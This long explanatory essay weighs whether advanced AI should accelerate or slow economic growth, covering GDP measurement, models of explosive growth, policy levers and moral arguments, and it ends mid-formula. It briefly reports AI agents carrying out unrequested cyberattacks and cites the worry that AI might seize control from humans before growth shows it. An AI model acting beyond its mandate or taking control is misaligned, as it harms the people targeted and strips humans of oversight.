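# Should advanced AI speed up or slow down economic growth, and who should decide?

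## What would go faster or slower

Advanced artificial intelligence might make the world economy grow far faster than it has over the last two centuries. People disagree about whether to welcome, restrain or redirect that acceleration and, separately, about who has the right to choose. Economists and AI researchers have argued over this for years, and in 2026 it became a practical political issue. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for this on the grounds that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably, while *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asked why the industry should police itself at all.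 Meanwhile, American economic growth was speeding up. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reported that annual rate and attributed it partly to investment in AI.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period. World output, or gross world product, is the same total for the whole world. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy, describes it as the world's population times its average income. World output can therefore double if population doubles, if average income doubles, or through some mix of the two.

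A growth rate is the percentage by which output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds its level a year earlier. American statisticians state quarterly growth at an annual rate, so 4.3% means that the economy grew by about 1.1% in three months and would grow by 4.3% if it kept up that pace for a year. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter, and on the same measure it was 0.2% at the end of 2025. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts the average since 1947 at 3.1%, so the 2026 figure of 4.3% is good but fairly ordinary.

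Small differences in the growth rate compound. If output grows at a rate *g* every year, it doubles after *T* years, where (1 + *g*)^*T* = 2, so *T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 47 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 |
| 3% | 23 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 7 | 11 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 706 |

The 3% row is roughly how fast the world economy has grown since 1900. The 30% row is the usual threshold for "explosive growth". Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, used it to ask whether growth could run at about ten times its recent rate this century. Growth doesn't have to stay that high for 25 years, which is hard to picture, to count as explosive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) counts growth as explosive when real world output in a year exceeds 130% of its highest level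 in any earlier year. Because the comparison is with the earlier peak, world output that fell from 100 to 60 in a disaster and then recovered to 90 would have grown by 50% without counting as explosive growth. The definition also uses output as statistical agencies would measure it, under conditions at least as good as today's, so a surge in wellbeing that never reached the statistics wouldn't qualify.

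Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ enormously. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 2% to American GDP over a decade with arguments for growth of more than 30% a year. The gap matters for politics as well as incomes. Over a four-year term, an economy growing 2% a year expands by 8%, while one growing 30% a year nearly triples, leaving the government with inherited laws that were mostly written for a much smaller economy.

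"Transformative AI", a related term that people use loosely, means AI able to change the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under his more detailed definition, AI would qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing some other world-changing technology. It would also qualify if it could perform, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of all wages. So would an AI technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drove the transition itself, in which case a society could change beyond recognition with no great rise in growth.

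Open Philanthropy used "transformative AI" to mean AI that would bring a larger change, on measures of human wellbeing and power, than the Black Death or the two world wars. It found that most people instead associated the term with something smaller, the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. According to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), some writers use the term for changes on the scale of electricity and others for far more drastic ones. Two people who disagree about whether to slow transformative AI may therefore be thinking of changes of different sizes.

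### What GDP leaves out

GDP measures production, so it leaves out several things people care about, including leisure and environmental damage. If AI let everyone finish a week's work in four days and take the fifth off, GDP would not change. The electricity from a gas plant adds to GDP, and so does money spent cleaning up afterwards, but the harm from the plant's emissions is not subtracted.

GDP is also a total, so a tenth of the population can account for all of a country's growth while everyone else's incomes stand still. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, one economist's reading of a single quarter, Baker (2026) welcomed the American growth figure but argued that most people were not seeing the benefit, because stock market gains were driving the rise in consumption.

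Free and very cheap goods cause a subtler problem, probably the most important one for AI. National accounts value things at roughly what people pay for them. Good legal advice from a free chatbot enters GDP mainly through the advertising or subscriptions that fund the chatbot, and if the advice replaces a lawyer's bill, measured output may fall. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, points out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the figures. Things also tend to get less weight in later measures of growth as AI makes them cheaper.

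Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, makes a different complaint in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, arguing that AI systems might seize control from humans before GDP accelerates at all. If that is right, a government that waits for the growth figures before acting could act too late. GDP still matters, since wages, tax revenue and the means to pay for hospitals all depend heavily on it, but faster growth doesn't reliably mean more benefit or more danger.

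### Four meanings of "faster"

Someone who wants AI to go faster or slower may mean the capability pace (how fast the best models improve), the deployment pace (how fast the economy puts existing AI to use), the growth of output, or the direction of technology (which uses and designs people develop). These are connected. Soto and colleagues write that when a technology has uses across the whole economy, its abilities usually improve and its costs fall first, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and measurable productivity gains come later.

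One common gauge of capability is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation, estimates for each model. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. As of mid-2026, time horizons on software tasks had been doubling every several months. Amodei is asking the industry to slow this kind of progress.

Even when a model can do a task, a firm has to pay up front to fit it into its own systems, and then pay to run it. Adoption has still been quick by historical standards. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55% of people and 37% of workers in the United States used generative AI by August 2025. Those figures don't measure how much they used it, and Soto and colleagues cite surveys of firms in which use remains shallow even where many firms report using AI.

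Economic output is the last thing to change, and it can lag by decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after it first adopted electricity. They doubt that AI must take as long, because software spreads over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They add that a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

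The direction of AI development also affects how fast the economy grows. RAND researchers simulated a "Tool World", where AI only ever assists people, and an "Agent World", where it can replace them completely. Annual GDP growth was 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World on average, but the median difference was 2.6, because a minority of very fast runs pulled up the mean. The researchers present the result as an upper bound, since Agent World assumes that advanced AI turns out safe and works as intended, which nobody has shown. On those assumptions, a society that chose assistive tools would give up some growth, perhaps a lot, even if it didn't intend to slow anything. Amodei (2026) similarly argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risks depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they build it.

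### Where the four come apart

If every company stopped training new models tomorrow but kept selling its existing ones, capabilities would almost stop improving, though engineers could still get more out of old models by building better software around them. Much current use is shallow, so firms could spend years finding work for the models they already have, and output growth might well rise during that time. Growth would not stay higher forever, because a fixed set of abilities can raise the level of output only so far. It could also dip at first, as companies cancelled orders for computers they had meant to use for training. A demand to stop training is therefore quite different from a demand to stop growth. Amodei proposes something milder than either, and says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training.

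The American data-centre boom shows the opposite combination, with GDP rising before AI has made most workers noticeably more productive. Construction and equipment count towards GDP as investment when companies pay for them, whether or not the finished building is ever useful. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

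But much of that money leaves the country. If an American firm buys a server from abroad for $1 million, investment rises by $1 million, net exports fall by $1 million, and GDP doesn't change. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) finds that chip design and the running of data centres are mainly American, while factories abroad make most of the chips and assemble most of the servers. The net effect on growth is positive but much smaller than headlines about spending suggest. In the first quarter of 2026, the economy grew at a rate of 2.1%, and Federal Reserve economists estimated that AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of that (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). AI's contribution would have been larger without imports, because net imports of computers and their parts alone took 0.45 points off growth.

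Experiments on particular tasks consistently find that AI raises productivity, but in July 2026 Soto and colleagues saw no clear sign that these gains were adding up across the economy. Productivity had grown faster in the industries most exposed to AI than elsewhere, but the trends had been fairly consistent over time. A programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make a firm 10% more productive if the delay is in testing or sales. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* gives the increase over the year to the third quarter of 2026, but that figure doesn't show whether AI's gains are adding up, since output per hour also rises when firms buy more equipment. The services sold from new data centres could still add to GDP soon, on a scale that Carpinelli and colleagues calculate would be comparable to the investment. For now, a limit on building data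 centres would lower growth almost at once, even if AI turned out to be a disappointment.

Suppose AI finds a cheap cure for Alzheimer's disease. Most patients are past working age, so few would return to a job. Some relatives who now care for them without pay would, which would raise GDP. But spending on nursing homes would fall, lowering GDP at least until the staff found other work, and sales of a cheap pill would add little. Growth might barely change, or even dip, though almost everyone would still count the cure among the best things technology has ever done. Amodei hopes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so measuring the effects of a slowdown only by lost GDP would leave out a large part of what it might delay.

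### How fast, and who decides

Whether AI should speed up growth is a separate question from who should decide. A person can want very fast growth but insist that the public vote on it, while another can want slow growth and be happy for a panel of experts to impose it over the public's objections. Many people hold other combinations, including the view that companies should go as fast as they like because the market is the right way to set the pace.

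Amodei and Karpf agree on more than the titles of their pieces suggest. Karpf accepts that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely and thinks the current free-for-all is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. Karpf objects to the remedy coming from Amodei, whose company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei wants governments to take part and writes that society must have a say in how people use the technology. A chief executive could be right about the pace without having the authority to set it, and a public with that authority could choose a pace that turned out badly.

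The two questions are connected because different people control different speeds. A company can decide by itself when to train its next model. The choices of millions of firms, workers and regulators determine how fast AI is deployed, and the direction of technology depends on investors and customers as much as on engineers. Nobody sets the growth rate of world output. A parliament or an electorate that wanted exactly 5% growth would have to act on something else, such as training runs, building permits or taxes, and then wait to see how much growth resulted.

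## How much growth AI could bring, and what could change it

American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, and none visibly changed the long-run rate. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026), a growth economist at Stanford, thinks it distinctly possible that AI will change it, but expects the change to come slowly. Other researchers who use similar models expect growth to explode within years. They disagree mostly about how much an economy still needs people once machines can do most of the work.

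### How growth could feed on itself

An economy can turn part of its output into more machines, but not into more workers. A bakery that doubles its ovens without hiring anyone won't bake twice as much bread, and a country that keeps adding machines to a fixed workforce gains less from each new one. AI that could do the workers' jobs would remove this limit, because a company could add labour by copying a trained model onto as many computers as it could afford. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic models of full automation, find that this alone would raise growth dramatically, even if AI did no research.

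AI could do research too. Better ideas raise the output of every machine, and higher output pays for more computers, some of which do more research. This feedback loop won't necessarily speed up, because useful ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If that happens quickly enough, each round adds less than the one before.

Erdil and Besiroglu derive the condition for an economy in which AI can do all the work. Output is *Y* = *A* × *K*^β, where *K* is the stock of machines (including AI), *A* is the level of technology, and β describes how much extra machines add. If β is 1, twice the machines produce twice the output. Technology improves at a rate proportional to *I*^λ / *A*^φ, where *I* is spending on research. A higher λ means that extra spending helps more, and a higher φ means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Growth keeps speeding up if

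λ/φ + β > 1.

To see why, suppose the economy doubles everything it invests. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^β, and doubling research spending can eventually sustain technology 2^(λ/φ) times as good. If together they more than double output, the economy has more than twice as much to invest next time, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If they less than double output, the feedback weakens.

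Using an estimate of how fast ideas have been getting harder to find, Erdil and Besiroglu put λ/φ at about 0.32, so β need only be about 0.68 for growth to explode. When AI can replace workers, β should be close to 1, because doubling every factory and its staff should roughly double output. Today people still do much of the work, so β is nearer to the share of income that goes to the owners of machines, roughly a third. The sum is then about 0.65, well below the threshold of 1, which is consistent with growth not having exploded already. The argument requires AI to replace people in nearly all work, but not to be cleverer than they are.

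Cheap AI workers might be enough for explosive growth even without new ideas. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that if an AI equal to the average American worker cost about $15,000 in chips and electricity, an economy that saved 20% of its income would grow by more than 30% a year. The $15,000 comes from a guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 calculations a second. If the true number is ten times higher, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. But the price of computing was halving every two and a half years, so an error of that size would delay explosive growth by about eight years.

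The loop could also start inside the AI industry, before AI can do most other jobs. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then find better algorithms. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others. In one simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Real output can't be infinite, so a singularity marks the point where the model stops being usable. Trammell and Korinek are more doubtful that automated research alone would transform the economy. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises the concern that some research has to happen in order, which may cause delays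 even with a million AI researchers if, for example, the next step depends on an experiment that takes a month.

### Weak links

Production needs many tasks, and doing some of them extremely well doesn't make up for doing others slowly. Economists call the slow ones weak links. The space shuttle Challenger was highly advanced, but it exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal failed in the cold. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but people aren't 100 million times more productive.

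The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 1 or more, an infinite supply of a single task would make total output infinite. When σ is below 1, the other tasks limit output. When σ is one half, the economy works exactly like a job with steps that follow one another. Suppose software takes up 2% of the time needed to make everything in the economy. If software became instant and free, everything would take 98% as long, so the economy could make 1/0.98 times as much in the same time, or about 2% more. For this value of σ, if a task with share *s* of output becomes free, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*).

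For other values of σ below 1, the factor is (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)), a formula from Jones and Tonetti's (2026) *Past Automation and Future A.I*. The gains depend heavily on σ, especially when a large share of the economy becomes free.

| What becomes free | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | +0.7% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work (a third of output) | +14% | +50% | +238% |

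Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, at which free cognitive work raises output by about 18%. In the published version of his essay, Jones assumes that cognitive labour is half of all inputs and still gets only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). The formula gives the same result if σ is 0.2.

One reason for choosing such a low number is that most of the studies Jones and Tonetti cite put the economy-wide elasticity between machines and workers at between 0.3 and 0.7, and in their model σ can't be higher than that elasticity. They also point to business spending on computing. Computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have bought enough of it to raise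 its share. This is good evidence about computers that need a person's instructions, but much weaker evidence about machines that can work without them.

The figures in the table also hold fixed the amount of work that goes into other tasks. But if AI did all cognitive work for free, accountants and programmers would look for other jobs, and more people would do the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar formula but let everything that AI frees up move to those tasks. On that assumption, with σ at 0.3, free cognitive work would add about 78% to output. Automating 90% of all tasks would multiply output roughly 30-fold, even with σ at one third. If that happened within ten years, growth would be explosive for a while. An accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the smaller gains are probably a better guide to the first few years and the larger ones to later decades.

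### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, letting workers move freely and including the loop between output, ideas and automation. To estimate how fast automation had gone in the past, they had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when machines took over each one. By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement heroic, and their estimates depend heavily on it. When they halve the automation rate, the 3.6-point minimum falls to 0.1.

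As before, the loop has a threshold. Growth in the model eventually explodes if a number Φ is above 1, where Φ is roughly

(0.5% + 1.43 × the automation rate) / 3%.

In the formula, 0.5% is how fast people improve at their tasks each year, which Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection, and 3% is how fast output grows at the start. Φ is just under 1 at the historical automation rate of 1.7%, and about 2 at the computer industry's rate of 4%. It reaches the threshold of 1 at an automation rate of about 1.75%, so a small error in the historical estimate could mean that Φ was above 1 in the past.

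In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises slowly to 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. The results look the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people permanently keep 3% of them. After that, growth explodes with full automation. If people keep some tasks, growth eventually falls to a low rate because they improve so slowly at those tasks.

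In the simulation, if machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential task. The simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, well above the actual rate, so its dates shouldn't be taken too literally. In a May 2026 talk, Jones presented newer numbers for this case, which he calls "Moore's Law everywhere". Growth on this path, his fastest, reaches 13% around 2040, less than half the usual threshold for explosive growth.

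These results have changed a lot within one year. Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, summarised a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February. In their model at that time, any explosion came after a 75-year delay, and infinite income was about two centuries away. That model already included weak links. The explosion before 2060 comes from assuming that machines improve much faster. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between.

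### The case for 30%

Critics mostly accept this arithmetic but dispute the assumptions. In the model, a new idea improves all tasks in fixed proportions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, observes that companies have every reason to aim their research at whichever task is holding them up. The model also doesn't allow anyone to spend money to add digital workers, or AI research to speed itself up separately from other research. Coey also doubts that numbers estimated from recent decades will stay the same once AI helps scientists choose what to work on. He admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than modeling them. Davidson and colleagues modeled some of them and found that bottlenecks don't overturn their result as long as automation moves fast enough.

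The blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, mainly because of robots. Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people will probably keep for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor thinks that by about 2030 machines will be better than people at any of these jobs that growth depends on. A shortage of energy would then limit growth more than a shortage of people, and a low σ between human and machine tasks would no longer matter. This is one blogger's forecast, and it assumes that the rapid progress on cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones. That might be right, but robots also have to be built in factories, which themselves take time to build.

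Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but warned against high confidence because their models extrapolate far beyond anything economists have observed. Storm, a fierce critic of the AI industry, cites a 2026 survey in which around 80% of 6,000 firms using generative AI reported no measurable effect on jobs or productivity over three years. That finding is compatible with explosive growth later, and growth statistics won't settle the question soon, because the early years look ordinary in most of these models.

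Better AI may not settle the disagreement about growth either. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from experts and found that they disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly AI will improve. Two economists could therefore watch the same model pass the same test and still disagree as much as before. They would learn more from the automation of physical work, where most of the proposed weak links are.

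### How a limit would reach output

A limit on building data centres would have the fastest effect on growth, because it would reduce investment. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* summarises a paper's estimate that the five largest cloud companies will raise their capital spending from $380 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, about 19% of American private fixed investment. Lower imports would partly offset the lost investment.

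The longer-run effect of a cap on data centres depends on how AI is used. If it mostly assists people, a shortage of computers makes it more expensive and firms use it less. If it replaces them, the number of computers determines the size of the workforce, so capping data centres would come close to capping growth. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated human workers, so an AI workforce large enough to transform the economy would need far more computers or far more efficient ones.

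A limit on training would take years to have much effect on output, because firms are still finding uses for the models they already have. A fixed cap on computing power also gets weaker with time. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that better software halves the computing needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, a developer who obeyed the cap could, after two and a half to four and a half years, match results that would have taken ten times as much computing when the cap was set. To keep the limit equally strict, a government would have to keep lowering it and monitor smaller and smaller computers.

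A limit on deployment, such as a law that bars AI from courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision, deliberately creates a weak link. It has little effect while people do most of that work anyway, but it could eventually matter more than any limit on training. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines did 95% of tasks infinitely well and people had to do the rest, output would rise about 3.6 times before counting any gain from workers changing jobs. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the tasks they keep. A country could therefore, in principle, take a large one-off gain from AI and avoid explosive growth by reserving a few essential tasks for people. This would work only if the economy couldn't do without those tasks and firms couldn't buy the same service from a country without the rule.

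On Jones and Tonetti's slow path, a policy that cancelled the whole acceleration would leave income in 2060 about 12% lower than it would otherwise have been, and income would reach the missed level about six years later. If growth were 30% a year, a one-year delay would leave income 23% lower. But even on the slow path, a badly designed limit could greatly reduce income, because ordinary growth also relies on automation. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023.

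### Whether anyone could slow it

All of this assumes a limit would hold. A common objection is that the pace is inevitable, because if one company or country holds back, another will go ahead. Erdil and Besiroglu largely agree. They think regulation could delay AI's economic effects but probably wouldn't prevent explosive growth, and they cite England's attempt to keep the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got machines, blueprints and workers out anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans.

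England's case is a poor test of restraint, because England was using the machines as fast as it could and only wanted to stop its rivals from doing the same. Nuclear power is a better test, because governments limited its use at home. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France, with the same technology available, still gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants. Neither outcome was inevitable, but a country that gives up reactors can burn gas or build wind farms instead, and loses little to its rivals by doing so.

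Erdil and Besiroglu think AI will be more like nuclear weapons, because it promises a decisive military advantage as well as enormous wealth. They call arms control imperfect, since it hasn't stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Yet more than eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have one, though many others could have built one. If the aim is to go slower, that is a considerable success. Erdil and Besiroglu also expect limits on the largest training runs to be enforceable for some time because those runs need so much hardware, though less so as training gets cheaper.

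The more growth AI offers, the harder restraint would be. If weak links hold the gains to a few percent a decade, a government gives up little by waiting and has little reason to cheat on an agreement. If AI could nearly triple an economy in four years, restraint would make a bigger difference, but the temptation to cheat would be huge.

If weak links do dominate, the choice about growth is also less urgent. Balsinde concludes that humanity may have time to deal with inequality and existential risk before growth takes off. Jones is more worried that the dangers may come before the benefits, because improving the economy means strengthening nearly every link, while an attacker only has to break one to do serious damage. An AI with superhuman programming skills could help someone hack the financial system or a virology lab decades before AI makes most people much richer.

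## The case for faster growth

People who want AI to speed up growth usually argue that faster growth would make later generations richer, lift poor countries out of poverty, keep politics tolerant, or bring life-saving medicine sooner. These arguments don't all support the same kind of speed, and the medical one depends heavily on how dangerous the AI would be.

### Compounding

The economist Tyler Cowen argued for growth on moral grounds in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) and summarised his case in *About this Issue*, a 2019 Cato Unbound debate. His premises are that almost everyone is better off in a much richer society, that slightly faster growth eventually makes a society much richer, and that people's wellbeing matters as much in the future as it does now. He concludes that societies should maximise sustainable growth, within limits set by absolute human rights. He counts leisure and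 a healthy environment as wealth, so he isn't proposing to maximise GDP as statisticians measure it.

Compounding is a strong argument for faster growth. After 55.5 years, an extra two percentage points of annual growth makes income three times what it would otherwise be. Cowen calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have had Mexico's standard of living. Pethokoukis (2025), in *AI: An Engine of Human Progress*, thinks AI could plausibly add 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points a year to American growth, which would make incomes 16% to 28% higher after 50 years.

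Compounding is a better argument for a permanently higher growth rate than for an early start. If a pause delays AI by a year and growth then follows the path it would have taken anyway, everyone stays a year behind. With 2% growth, income is about 2% lower in each later year, and that percentage gap does not grow over time.

Extra income also matters less to people who already have a lot. Economists often assume that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling adds the same amount. An extra $2,000 for someone who earns $2,000 then adds as much wellbeing as an extra $50,000 for someone who earns $50,000. Another common assumption is that wellbeing has a ceiling, and that doubling a person's income halves their distance from it. In that case, someone who earns $50,000 would gain no more from unlimited income than they gained by going from $25,000 to $50,000.

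Cowen accepts that, past a certain level of comfort, a utilitarian has only modest reasons to want more wealth. He replies that wealth also brings creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces, which he values for their own sake. Pethokoukis cites a study in which the economists Charles Jones and Peter Klenow built a measure of welfare from consumption, life expectancy, leisure and inequality. Across 134 countries, it had a correlation of 0.95 with GDP per person. This is good evidence that rich countries are better places to live than poor ones, but much weaker evidence about life at incomes ten times America's, which no country in the study had.

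I think the bigger problem for Cowen's argument is unequal shares.

In the past, richer societies paid higher wages because they still needed workers. If AI tripled output but cut workers' share of income from about two thirds to a sixth, workers would earn 25% less in total, and Cowen's first premise would be false for most of them. Growth would make the loss cheap to compensate, since a transfer of about 6% of the larger economy would cover it, but somebody would still have to decide to pay it. Cowen opposes redistribution where it damages growth, but in this economy his argument would still depend on some.

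Joshua Kim, who replied to Cowen in the debate, asks why people today should make sacrifices for grandchildren who will be much richer regardless. Kim would rather spend more on community colleges and raise the minimum wage. Cowen answers that good spending on education also raises growth, so the conflict is smaller than Kim suggests. His point about education is fair, but his answer leaves open what to do when growth and equality do conflict.

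### Poor countries

The objection about diminishing returns is much weaker where people are poor. Pethokoukis cites the economist Max Roser's figures that 85% of humanity lives on less than $30 a day, compared with 14% of Danes, and that the world economy would have to grow fivefold to bring global poverty down to Denmark's level. That would take 54 years at 3% growth, 17 years at 10% and about six at 30%. If redistribution alone can't close a gap that large, and AI can raise growth, slowing AI would keep billions poor for longer.

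The argument is weakest in assuming that AI-led growth would reach poor people. If world output grows fivefold but the growth happens in California, Malawi gains little. Cowen's favourite example is South Korea, which was as poor as much of sub-Saharan Africa in the early 1960s. Pethokoukis points to the more than a billion people who have left extreme poverty since 1990, partly thanks to global supply chains. In both cases, growth reached poor people largely by employing them. If robots become cheaper than factory workers in Bangladesh, a rich country has less reason to buy from Bangladesh. The profits would go mainly to whoever owned the AI, and a government that wanted to tax those profits would usually have an obligation to its own voters first.

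Some benefits would reach poor countries anyway. A nurse in a village without a doctor could get expert advice from a cheap phone, and a farmer could find out what is killing the maize. Pethokoukis mostly has in mind AI that assists workers and spreads gradually. With that kind of AI, poor countries could gain a lot while keeping their export jobs. The poverty argument therefore supports widespread deployment of useful tools much more strongly than it supports the fastest possible automation.

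### Tolerant politics

In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argued that people judge how well they are doing partly against their own past and partly against other people. When most people are living better than they used to, they worry less about their rank and are more willing to let others get ahead. Growth therefore tends to make a society more tolerant and democratic, while stagnation does the opposite. In Pethokoukis's summary of the American evidence, civil rights and social programmes expanded in the booms of the late 19th and mid-20th centuries, and the downturns of the 1890s and 1970s brought backlashes against minorities and welfare.

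A few episodes from one country can't establish a general law, and the Great Depression fits the pattern poorly because it produced the New Deal. Even if Friedman is right, the political effect of growth depends on whether most people's living standards rise. Suppose output grows by 20% a year while wages fall by 3%. After a four-year presidential term, the economy has doubled and wages are 11% lower. Workers are worse off than before and have fallen far behind the owners of AI, so by Friedman's reasoning, politics would become angrier.

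A government could prevent this by sending everyone a share of the proceeds. With output doubling every four years, even a small fixed share would soon be worth a lot. But most of people's income would then depend on a political decision about how to divide the money, which could make politics more zero-sum even as everyone got richer.

Fast growth may also cause trouble by itself. Pethokoukis reports that Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks 30% growth for 25 years would bring so much upheaval that a political backlash would be inevitable. He also cites a 2022 study led by Daron Acemoglu, which found that support for democracy is strongest where it brings growth and stability. A country can easily have both when it grows 2% a year, but it might have to choose between them at 20%.

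### The lives lost to delay

*Fortune* (2023) quotes a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but people slowed it down. He argues that AI will bring life-saving medicine, and that people will die waiting for it if AI is slowed. *Fortune* objects that hardly anyone wants to slow AI in medicine, and that AI could also end lives. The first objection only partly succeeds. A government could exempt medical software from a slowdown, but if general-purpose models turn out to be the best at medical research, limiting them will delay cures too.

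The second objection calls for a calculation. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.7% of humanity. Suppose AI would end all these deaths, but has a probability *p* of killing everyone when it arrives. A year's delay costs a fraction *d* of the population and lowers the probability of extinction by Δ. Launching now saves a fraction 1 − *p* of the people alive today, on average, and waiting saves (1 − *d*)(1 − *p* + Δ). Waiting is better if

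Δ > *d*(1 − *p*)/(1 − *d*).

When *p* is small, a year's delay for safety work saves lives overall only if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 9% would meet that threshold, but cutting it from 2% to 1.8% would not, and the delay would lead to more deaths overall.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

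| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI ends all deaths, and only people alive today count | 0.7 points |
| The risk of extinction is 50% to begin with | 0.35 points |
| AI prevents only half of deaths | 0.35 points |
| A year's delay to AI delays medicine by three months | 0.18 points |
| Medicine adds 10 years to each life it saves, and extinction costs each person 40 | 0.18 points |
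| 100 billion future people count as much as people alive today | 0.05 points |

At today's rate, about a hundred billion people would be born in 750 years. The threshold would rise instead if AI would protect people from pandemics or nuclear war, because a year without it would leave them exposed for longer. A badly run pause could also make AI more dangerous, in which case the pause would not be justified at any threshold.

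The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches a conclusion much more favourable to speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years averages about 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

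The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, which makes it a poor guide to whether to wait. Bostrom also calculates the best delay. If safety work reduces the remaining risk at a continuous rate *r*, the best delay in years is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

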